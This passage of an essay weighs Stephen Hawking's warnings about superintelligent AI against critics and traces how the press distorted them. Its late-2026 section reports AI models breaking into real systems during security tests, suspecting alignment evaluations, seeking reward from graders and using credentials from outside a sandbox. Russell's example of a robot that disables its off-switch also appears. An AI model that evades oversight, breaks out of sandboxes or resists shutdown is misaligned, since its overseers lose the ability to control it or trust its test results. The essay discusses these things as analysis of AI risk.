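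Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had more practical doubts. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in 2014, three weeks before Hawking's BBC interview, he calls it an "intellectual shortcut" to say that computation and brains are the same thing. He writes that early computer designers used simple models of neurons as a guide, and that people now use computers as a metaphor for brains. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behaviour before he would take seriously the idea of simulating a human cortex. Six months later, Hawking used an earthworm's brain as his example of something that works much as a computer does, but he offered no such simulation.

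Hawking's claim was about what a computer can achieve, and a computer might outperform people by methods quite unlike theirs, as chess programs do.

Brooks's main objection was that AI had no intentions. Deep learning could help a machine sort pictures of cats, he wrote, without helping it know what a cat is or want anything. His Roomba circles over a patch of floor while its sensors detect dirt in the airflow, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. A malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and Brooks thought both were very far off. The Robot Report later quoted him describing AI systems as "very narrow tools".

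This was a fair description of the AI of 2014, and Hawking agreed that existing systems were primitive. As an argument about future systems, it depends on what "intention" means. Chalmers suggests measuring intelligence only by behaviour. If a system produces superintelligent results, it will transform the world whether or not it is conscious or truly understands anything. An AI that chooses effective steps towards a goal could be dangerous even if Brooks would deny that it wanted the goal.

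Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet the chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide. Kelly is right that no single scale can rank all minds, but Hawking's argument only requires a machine to be better than people at the things that give them control, such as planning, inventing and persuading.

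### How fast a machine could improve itself

The third step is I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers explains why the process would continue. If people designed the first machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, it can design a machine better than itself, which can do the same, and so on. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

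A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this reasoning leaves open. Suppose that an AI takes 12 months to redesign itself, and that each later redesign takes half as long as the one before. The redesigns take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. However many of them there are, they all fit within 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.5) = 24

Suppose instead that each redesign takes 20 per cent longer than the last, because the easy improvements have gone. The redesigns take 12, 14.4, 17.3 months and so on. The tenth takes more than five years and the first ten take about 26 years in total, so the machine keeps improving but there is no intelligence explosion.

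Each redesign takes less time than the last only if the new machine speeds up the design work by more than the next improvement has become harder to find. The total time depends on how much shorter each redesign is. If each took 10 per cent less time than the last, the whole series would take ten years instead of two.

The illustration also assumes that every redesign improves the machine about as much as the last. If the first made it 10 per cent more capable, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, even an endless series of redesigns, each completed faster than the one before, would leave it only about 21 per cent more capable than at the start.

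Chalmers separates this kind of growth in intelligence from a "speed explosion", in which computers merely run faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a speed explosion in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Chalmers notes that physics would stop any such series before it reached infinity, though he sees little reason to think human brains are near the limit.

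Hawking cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, as his reason for expecting computers to overtake people within a century, then moved on to self-redesign without separating the two ideas. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

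Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a word disputed in a post published by Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP). Its author thinks designing machines may be like playing chess, where more computing power brings diminishing gains. For example, if a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post shows that Good wasn't justified in ruling this out, but it doesn't show that machine design works this way. Yudkowsky, who takes the danger far more seriously, also treats the returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence as an open problem.

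The philosopher David Thorstad went further and argued that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his case, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in step with transistor counts, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which nobody thinks happened. Exponential growth in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

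That is good evidence against extrapolating from hardware. It is weaker evidence about a machine that improves its own algorithms, and whether progress is "linear" depends on the measure. On the chess rating scale, each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad acknowledges that the intelligence explosion hypothesis has distinguished defenders, including Russell, and that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers accept it.

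Hawking's conclusion can hold without an intelligence explosion, because a machine that improves slowly can still overtake people if the improvements don't run out first. Slow improvement would give people time to notice and correct problems, and several of the more optimistic researchers were counting on that.

### Time to prepare

Brooks expected AI with real intentions to take "most likely, centuries". If researchers were spectacularly lucky, he wrote, they might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and forecasters tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, but this also weakens his own estimate of centuries, which deserves no more trust than a non-expert's estimate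 of decades.

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Because companies were already spending heavily to build more capable AI, he thought a better comparison would be a project to move everyone to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe.

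Ng could reasonably have replied that starting too early can waste a lot of effort, because it is hard to design a safeguard for a machine whose workings nobody can yet describe. Russell's comparison to an asteroid is misleading in this respect, since astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path. Russell's argument still justifies some research, which is mostly what Hawking asked for.

Russell liked to tell a story about how quickly expert opinion can fail. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing the idea of extracting energy from atoms. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell puts the gap at about 16 hours in *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview by the writer Martin Ford. One story can't show that AI was close in 2014, and Russell refused to give a date, though when pressed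 he said he expected it within his children's lifetime.

Rollo Carpenter, whom the BBC had interviewed for balance, was closer to Hawking on timing than his role in the story suggests. He said engineers were a long way from having the computing power or algorithms for full AI, but that it would come in the next few decades. Unlike Hawking, he thought people would stay in charge. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft agreed, saying in January 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI, because they would be proactive about how they used it.

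Carpenter and Horvitz were in effect disputing Hawking's contrast between fast machines and slow evolution. According to Tech Monitor, Hawking did allow in his London talk that genetic engineering might raise human intelligence too, "but not so fast". People normally control dangerous things with laws, inspections, tests and other machines, however, not by becoming cleverer. Hawking's fourth step ignores these methods, and it is the weakest part of his argument as he stated it. But Carpenter and Horvitz gave little reason to think that such methods would work on something more intelligent than the people using them. In the past, people mostly used these methods on machines that couldn't plan around them.

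In 1967, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, worried that AI would arrive suddenly. *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (Dowe, 2014), written two days after the BBC interview, quotes his prediction that people would go from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine within a month or so. Dowe, a computer scientist who shared Hawking's concern, added that systems might go wrong without any conscious takeover, and might run so fast that people would find them hard to turn off.

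### Harm without malice

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly said that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Hawking had answered this objection on Reddit with Steve Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, and Russell answers LeCun the same way. A machine doesn't have to fear death to avoid it, because it can't achieve its objective if it is dead. LeCun's point therefore rules out jealousy and pride in machines, but not self-preservation.

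Hawking did not explain why an AI system's goals would be wrong in the first place, but Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. To get the best possible score, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, since doing so doesn't lower its score. If people care about one of those variables but forgot to put it in the objective, the result may be terrible. For example, a program told only to maximise a factory's output could pollute a river, because its objective doesn't include keeping the river clean. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

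Brooks thought this kind of story contradicted itself, because a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would also understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that the program might understand this but have no reason to act on it, because those problems aren't part of its objective. He said that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to certain addresses. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

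Russell is persuasive about machines that pursue a fixed objective, which he calls the "standard model" of AI, but less so when he writes as though every capable AI must work this way. A system might instead learn a rough but decent sense of what people want, or have no single objective guiding everything it does. The mathematics shows that leaving something out of an objective can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often developers will build systems that pursue an objective hard enough for that to happen.

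Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition, thought the whole discussion focused on the wrong problem. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responds directly to news reports about Hawking and Musk. He imagines cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people, and thinks it doesn't matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them. For him, the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to control that part whoever or whatever directs it. He writes that talk of superintelligence lets technologists avoid this political problem. It also works like a religion, in his view, because it hides the people whose work makes the software possible, such as the translators who are paid nothing for the texts that translation programs rely on.

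Controlling dangerous equipment is sensible whatever one thinks of AI, and Hawking signed a letter against autonomous weapons. But he worried about a machine that could find its own actuators, by persuading people or breaking into other computers, and the drone example leaves that out. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some of Lanier's respondents had misunderstood the usual case for worry, probably because they hadn't had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MIRI also thought the book had heavily informed Hawking's comments, though the joint article came out before it.

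### Why an off-switch may not be enough

According to Russell, AI researchers most often replied that people could always switch the machine off. Hawking answered this with his joke about the computer that fuses its own plug. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch, so relying on it is as little help as planning to beat a champion Go program by putting the stones in the right places.

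His example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off, it can't fetch the coffee, so a sufficiently intelligent robot, even one with no will to live, will disable the switch and possibly anyone who tries to use it.

Russell proposes to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a robot still tries to fetch the coffee, but it allows for the many other things people care about, including some it can't identify. If someone reaches for its off switch, the robot infers that it was probably about to do something they would dislike, so letting them press it is the better choice by the robot's own standards.

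Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives an action a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10. If the robot simply goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner uses the switch only when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. Letting the owner decide is therefore better by 4 points. But if the robot is certain that the action is good, the expected value is 10 points either way, so it gains nothing by letting the owner decide.

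Russell calls this advantage a margin of safety, and says it shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. He also says the proof holds only in a simplified framework. In the example, the owner always knows what is good for them and reaches the switch in time, and the robot really is trying to serve them. Researchers would have to ensure all of this in a real system. Even so, Russell's proposal challenges the fatalism in Hawking's joke, because it implies that whether a machine resists being switched off depends on how people design it.

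### The charge of Luddism

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, compared the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He also complained that predictions of doom often ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The foundation's president singled out Hawking and Musk.

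Etzioni's charge that the warnings leave out the benefits of AI is wrong about Hawking's speeches and articles. He has a better case against the short interviews, which mostly did leave them out. Russell compares the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites because they want to control the fission reaction. He adds that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held back nuclear power far more than any warning, so people who want the benefits of AI have good reason to care about its dangers.

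Etzioni's comparison and the award concern the motives of the people giving the warnings and the effect of those warnings on the public. They don't address any of the five steps in Hawking's argument, and someone who is afraid of new technology can still be right about a particular machine.

### The five steps in late 2026

Brooks's estimate of centuries now looks badly wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026), though another group disputes the credit for the method. Two months later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). These results are strong evidence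 for Hawking's claim that computers can match or exceed what brains achieve, though they don't settle whether brains and computers work alike.

AI systems don't yet match human professionals across the board. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for its newest model. That is very fast progress, but more than half the projects still fall below professional standard. Russell had told Ford that early general systems would be "very spiky", far better than people at some things and stunted at others.

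So far, the evidence on self-improvement is that AI helps people build AI. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That fits the early part of either worked example. To tell which example is closer, researchers would need to know whether the speed-up is outpacing the growing difficulty of the work, and a few months of good progress isn't enough evidence to determine that.

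The rest is forecast, and forecasters disagree. The AI Futures Project thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked an expert panel when AI will beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median answer was 2050. These are different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but all of them fall well within the hundred years that Hawking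 allowed in 2015.

People can also affect the pace. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In the illustration with halving intervals, if each redesign had to take at least three months, the intervals would stop shrinking after the third. There would then be no explosion, though the machine would still be redesigned four times a year.

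People's ability to keep up with AI now depends less on evolution, which was Hawking's framing, than on whether they can still check what the machines are doing. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Other researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic describes progress with such tools but says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

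Recent incidents also provide direct evidence on goals. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The models' behavior is close to what Hawking meant by competence without malice. It also weakens Lanier's argument, since the models acted on the outside world through an ordinary network connection.

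Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested something closer to LeCun's claim. They took versions of an OpenAI model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. This preference came from training that rewarded whatever the grader scored highly, though nobody had intended to create it.

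Developers can reduce such behaviour, at least in tests. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent.

Researchers have observed AI systems exceeding people at some hard tasks, speeding up AI research and acting against their operators' intent. A runaway series of redesigns and a machine that people permanently fail to stop remain forecasts. These forecasts no longer come mainly from outside the field. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests.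 Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

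## How individual news stories carried the warnings

Very little of the argument about goals, off-switches and self-improvement fits into a news story. Readers usually got a sentence or two from Hawking under a headline someone else wrote, often beside a picture of a robot. Reporters also copied from one another, so one can trace a phrase from outlet to outlet and see who changed it.

### The article that ran twice

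The joint article of April 2014 began when National Public Radio, the American broadcaster, phoned Russell to ask for an interview about the film *Transcendence*, he told Ford. He was living in Paris, where it hadn't opened, so he saw it during a stopover in Boston. He recognised his own department, computer science at Berkeley, on the screen, then watched a terrorist shoot an AI professor played by Johnny Depp. He remembers shrinking in his seat. The article was "at least superficially, a review of the movie", he said, but its real point was that people could cede control of their future to machines.

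Russell, the only computer scientist among the four authors, didn't explain how the three physicists came to join him. The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview with Tegmark, credits him with having "rallied" Hawking and the others. Neither account describes the article as Hawking's idea.

Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* dates the Huffington Post's version of the warning to 19 April, twelve days before The Independent's. The Atlantic remarked that the Huffington Post piece had drawn little notice. The Independent's version prompted rewrites within days.

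The two texts were almost identical, and the obvious difference is the headline, so they look like a good test of how much Hawking's fame mattered. "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" contains no name and takes some effort to read. The Independent's headline began with "Stephen Hawking:" followed by a quoted sentence about *Transcendence* and whether people take AI seriously enough. That sentence isn't in the article. The photo caption also named Hawking but none of his co-authors.

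The comparison is only weak evidence of the headline's effect, though. Hawking's name came first in the byline both times, so people who opened the first version could see that he had signed it. The two printings also differed in outlet, country, readership and date, as well as headline. The first appeared on Easter Saturday, when fewer people are likely to want to read an essay on AI. Some of the attention in May may have come from people who had already seen the piece in April. To measure the headline's effect alone, an editor would have had to publish the article once and show each headline to a random half of the readers.

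Some writers noticed the first version, in the Huffington Post. Wei quoted its closing paragraphs in a blog post, and Live Science cited it in December.

A small difference in wording helps trace the copies. In the Huffington Post, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". In The Independent this became "our worst mistake in history". The science site io9, the American news site TheBlaze and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute all quoted "worst mistake in history", so they took the wording from The Independent or from someone who had copied it. Three copies aren't a proper sample, but they show the second version spreading.

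io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* also changed what the mistake was. For the four authors, the mistake would be to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. In io9's headline, the mistake is AI itself. io9 went on to reprint three long paragraphs of the article, but the sentence about the mistake isn't in them, so readers could only discover the switch by clicking through. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) described the mistake correctly but put robots in the headline and the first sentence. The word "robot" doesn't occur in the article.

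Klee objected to the alarm in the Daily Dot article *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, calling the column "measured" and pointing out that it called for more attention to long-term outcomes, not an end to AI research. That is correct, but Klee makes the warning too mild by reducing it to keeping computers away from nuclear weapons and omitting the passage in which machines redesign themselves and people may be unable to control them. Klee and io9 each conveyed only half of the column.

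Accounts of the article soon left out Hawking's co-authors. The Future of Humanity Institute credited the warning to Hawking alone in its own notice, even though it worked on the subject and the article names it. In response to the article, which four people had signed, a writer whom Singularity Weblog calls SU coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for fearful reactions to strong AI. CSER was an exception and listed Tegmark and Russell ahead of Hawking.

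### An answer at a product launch

Hawking's remark about the end of the human race came out of a launch for assistive software. Intel explained in its press release that the new system let him search the web without steering a mouse around the screen, and noted that quadriplegia and motor neurone disease affect more than 3 million people worldwide.

Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, interviewed him that day. The BBC listed the speech system, an adult website and the threat from AI as the subjects on the full interview's page. When Cellan-Jones asked about AI, Hawking talked about human extinction. In a companion piece, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, Cellan-Jones explains that he asked the question because machine learning experts at SwiftKey had helped to upgrade the speech system's predictive text.

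The BBC put "could end mankind" in the headline of its main story, but also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who was more hopeful. In Cellan-Jones's companion piece, SwiftKey's co-founder Ben Medlock welcomed Hawking's remark but advised readers to take any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Alex Leveringhaus, an Oxford moral philosopher, wanted a public debate but doubted that the dilemmas were new. Cellan-Jones opened the piece by writing that the end of the human race "is in sight if we develop full artificial intelligence", which is much firmer than Hawking's "could", but he concluded that Hawking's scenario might be a distant nightmare.

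Other outlets wrote up the interview within a day. Pakistan's The Express Tribune published a report from the international news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) as *Stephen Hawking warns AI 'could spell end of human race'* (2014). The technology site The Register and the London business paper City A.M. wrote their own reports. The table compares how the three reports covered the interview, in which Hawking also called existing AI "very useful" and talked about the dangers of the internet.

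| Outlet | Headline | "Very useful" | Internet remarks | Anyone who disagreed | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune (AFP) | Stephen Hawking warns AI 'could spell end of human race' | Kept | Kept | Nobody | The *Terminator* films |
| The Register | Hawking: RISE of the MACHINES could DESTROY HUMANITY | Kept | Kept | Nobody | "True" AI in place of "full" AI |
| City A.M. | Stephen Hawking: Artificial intelligence could end the human race | Dropped | Dropped | Nobody | A "robot revolution", the Turing test, Musk's "demon" |

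In the interview, Hawking called for action only when he discussed the internet. He cited the new head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, who had called the internet a command centre for criminals and terrorists. Hawking wanted internet companies to do more about this without sacrificing freedom and privacy. The Register put the demand in its subheading, while AFP placed it well below his warning that AI could end humanity.

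Leaving out the sceptics, Carpenter and Medlock, probably mattered more, because readers had no sign that people who built this sort of software were less worried than Hawking.

Some stories also dropped Hawking's "could" or changed it to "will". Silicon UK ran its story under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Will End Us", and its summary added that mankind faces "judgement day", which is also the subtitle of the second *Terminator* film. The Register kept "could" in its headline, but its story began by saying that Hawking had once again predicted that AI "will spell humanity's doom". The Independent left the word out and wrote that machines that can think "pose a threat to our very existence". Gènéthique, a French bioethics site, quoted Hawking as warning about "autonomous human intelligence", probably because someone had translated his words into French and back.

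Some outlets did better. TechNewsWorld printed the whole passage, including "very useful", and MPR News' *Are you concerned about advances in artificial intelligence?* (2014) turned it into a question for the audience. Breaking News English's *Famous scientist says A.I. could destroy us* (2014), a lesson for English learners, included both the warning that robots could mean "the death of us all" and the point that AI had helped many people.

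AFP then asked experts what they thought and published their responses on 6 December, four days after the interview, in *Artificial intelligence: Hawking's fears stir debate* (2014). Some agreed that people should take even a distant threat seriously, while others thought the warning overblown. One pointed out that robots still did badly in surroundings full of noise and movement because they lacked common sense. In Dawn's copy of the story, Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, says she is pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" has spoken out, because she has been saying the same thing for years. AFP was now quoting her on it because Hawking had said it too. But readers learned of the disagreement only if their newspaper also ran the second story.

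Editors also changed the emphasis of replies to Hawking. The Conversation published David Dowe's response under a title that mentioned the end of humankind. The World Economic Forum republished it under a title about whether Hawking was right "to worry", though both versions opened with the same words.

### One speech and three verdicts

Hawking gave a short, balanced speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre in October 2016. The University of Cambridge published the full transcript under a licence that allowed reuse, so nobody had to rely on an offhand answer. The university took its own headline from his line about AI being the best or worst thing to happen to humanity.

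Silicon UK used the same line in its headline, but wrote that Hawking "seems to have mellowed his stance". TechRadar said he "sat on the proverbial fence". A third outlet headlined its story *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence*.

Each verdict fits the parts of the speech that the outlet chose to quote. Silicon UK and TechRadar both printed his hopes of ending disease and repairing nature. Both left out his warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in the history of our civilisation. They also omitted the weapons, the oppression of the many by the few, the economic disruption and the machine with a will that conflicts with ours. IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* included all of these. (Silicon UK and TechRadar both credit The Guardian, so they may have inherited part of their selection.)

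Silicon UK found Hawking milder, though his balanced wording was two and a half years old by then. Its own 2014 headline had changed his "could spell the end" to "Will End Us", so anyone who compared the speech with that headline would naturally think he had calmed down.

The Conversation, by contrast, introduced the speech by reporting that Hawking had "reiterated his concerns" that AI could spell the end for humanity, and only then mentioned that he had acknowledged the benefits. The words about spelling the end aren't in the speech but come from the BBC interview, which by then had become the standard summary of anything he said about AI.

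Fortune's portrayal of Hawking's views also shifted within days in November 2017, though his opinion probably changed little in that time. On a Friday, *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Emily Price, 2017) presented his interview with Wired as a prediction that robots will replace humanity completely. The following Tuesday, the magazine published Detrick's report on the Lisbon speech, with a headline saying Hawking "Isn't Sure" whether AI will end poverty or kill us all. History News Network carried a report of the same speech under the words "worst event in the history of our civilization". Four months later, after his death, Fortune (2018) wrote that his views on AI "weren't entirely gloomy".

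### Terminators

AFP quoted Hawking at length in its first report, and he doesn't mention *The Terminator* in any of the quotations. The agency added the comparison itself, writing that "the scientist said" AI could overtake mankind and then, after a comma, "a scenario like that envisaged in the 'Terminator' movies". A hurried reader could easily take the whole sentence as Hawking's.

A hurried editor could also mistake AFP's Terminator comparison for Hawking's own. The South China Morning Post's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind*, makes the comparison part of his warning, and the picture shows Christian Bale in *Terminator Salvation*. Gulf News similarly changed AFP's description of Hawking. AFP had called him "one of the world's most brilliant living scientists", but above the same text, Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial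 intelligence 'could spell end of human race'* calls him the "World's most brilliant living scientist".

News coverage repeatedly referred to science fiction films. The BBC illustrated Cellan-Jones's fairly sceptical companion piece with Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. AFP's article on the experts, as printed by Egypt Independent, opened with HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* before mentioning Hawking. In January 2015, IFLScience ran Luntz's *Scientists and Engineers Warn Of The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence*, a story about the research letter, with a picture caption about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators", although the letter had only asked for more research.

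The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". Such stories typically show an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, and they combine up to three misconceptions: that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious, from machines turning evil, or from robots. The institute argues that an AI with the wrong goals could do harm with only an internet connection. The institute had its own reasons to want the subject to look respectable, but its criticism fits most of these stories.

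Still, the plot of the *Terminator* films is somewhat like the argument about off-switches, since a military computer network called Skynet turns on people when they try to shut it down. Wei took the joint article seriously but still used the heading *We should take Skynet seriously*, and Hawking and his co-authors had used a Hollywood thriller to get readers' attention. But a picture of a metal skeleton with a gun doesn't explain why a machine nobody designed to be hostile would do any harm, which was the part of the argument readers most needed.

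Russell thought the imagery also hindered the campaign against autonomous weapons. He told Ford that people kept imagining "Skynet and Terminators" and so dismissed such weapons as science fiction. He and his colleagues made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, to show that the technology was already feasible.

### Other people's letters

AI researchers far outnumbered celebrities among the signatories of both 2015 open letters, but news outlets named the celebrities in their headlines. ITPro ran the headline *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, and the line below it listed Musk, followed by "dozens of scientists, professors and experts".

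Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for their stories about the January letter. According to the magazine, news outlets were presenting a mild document as a call to protect humanity from machines and restrict research. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write it. Reporters could add what looked like context with "endlessly recycled quotes from Musk and Hawking", which was much quicker than calling a researcher. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that its purpose was partly to calm this kind of alarm. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was dismayed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence.

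Popular Science also accused journalists of lying, which goes too far, because the document attached to the letter did discuss superintelligence. The magazine soon had to update its article, after Musk promised $10 million for research through the institute and said that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. It conceded that it might have underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

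The weapons letter in July was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), the Boston public broadcaster. His name is missing from the headlines, which included The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking: Terminate killer robots before they terminate us*. The Week's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, hundreds more urge global ban* mentioned the other signatories without naming them. Informed Comment's *Ban real-life Terminator Robots! So say Hawking, Wozniak, Musk, Chomsky* (2015) named four famous people, none of them an AI researcher. This was the second time in fifteen months that Russell had helped to start something the press presented as Hawking's. An editor could reasonably reply that most readers had never heard of Russell and would have skipped a story with his name in the headline.

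Pairing Hawking with other famous people also blurred what each of them thought. The Financial Times linked his warning in December 2014 to those of "several Silicon Valley tycoons", and Silicon Republic linked it to Musk's. City A.M. quoted Musk's line about summoning a demon directly after Hawking's answer, which suggested malice, though Hawking would later write that malice wasn't the real risk. The Future of Life Institute says a sceptic who knew the position of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates only from a British tabloid might think he expected superintelligence soon. It adds that people who knew Andrew Ng, on the other side of the debate, only from his joke about overpopulation on Mars might wrongly assume he didn't care about safety. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* found that both camps had appeared "in caricature", with headlines that suggested either doom or a reprieve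 from it.

### Hawking's complaint

In October 2015, Hawking complained on Reddit that the media often misrepresent people. He was right about the stories that added robots and evil machines or changed his "could" to "will". His complaint is weaker against stories that reported a warning of doom, because he did tell the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race, and he repeated most of that answer in Beijing eighteen months after the Reddit complaint. A reporter who printed the whole sentence hadn't misrepresented him. The stories lacked his argument that a competent AI could be dangerous without malice, but he didn't spell that out until he wrote on Reddit, ten months after the quotation had been reported worldwide.

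### Old warnings as new ones

Publications kept using Hawking's answer to the BBC for years. In February 2016, a book extract that the online magazine Edge listed as *Book excerpt* (2016) opened with it. On 1 May 2023, more than five years after Hawking's death, the New York Post ran a story about his warning that AI could mean the end of the human race.

Snopes (2023), the fact-checking site, checked the story and rightly rated the quotation as correctly attributed. It also gave the year of the interview and explained that the subject was back in the news because technology leaders and scientists had published an open letter about systems like ChatGPT that March. According to Snopes, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI on 2 May, one day after the Post's story. Hinton had helped to invent deep learning and was talking about the systems of 2023, whereas Hawking, who had since died,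 had been asked about the software in his speech computer.

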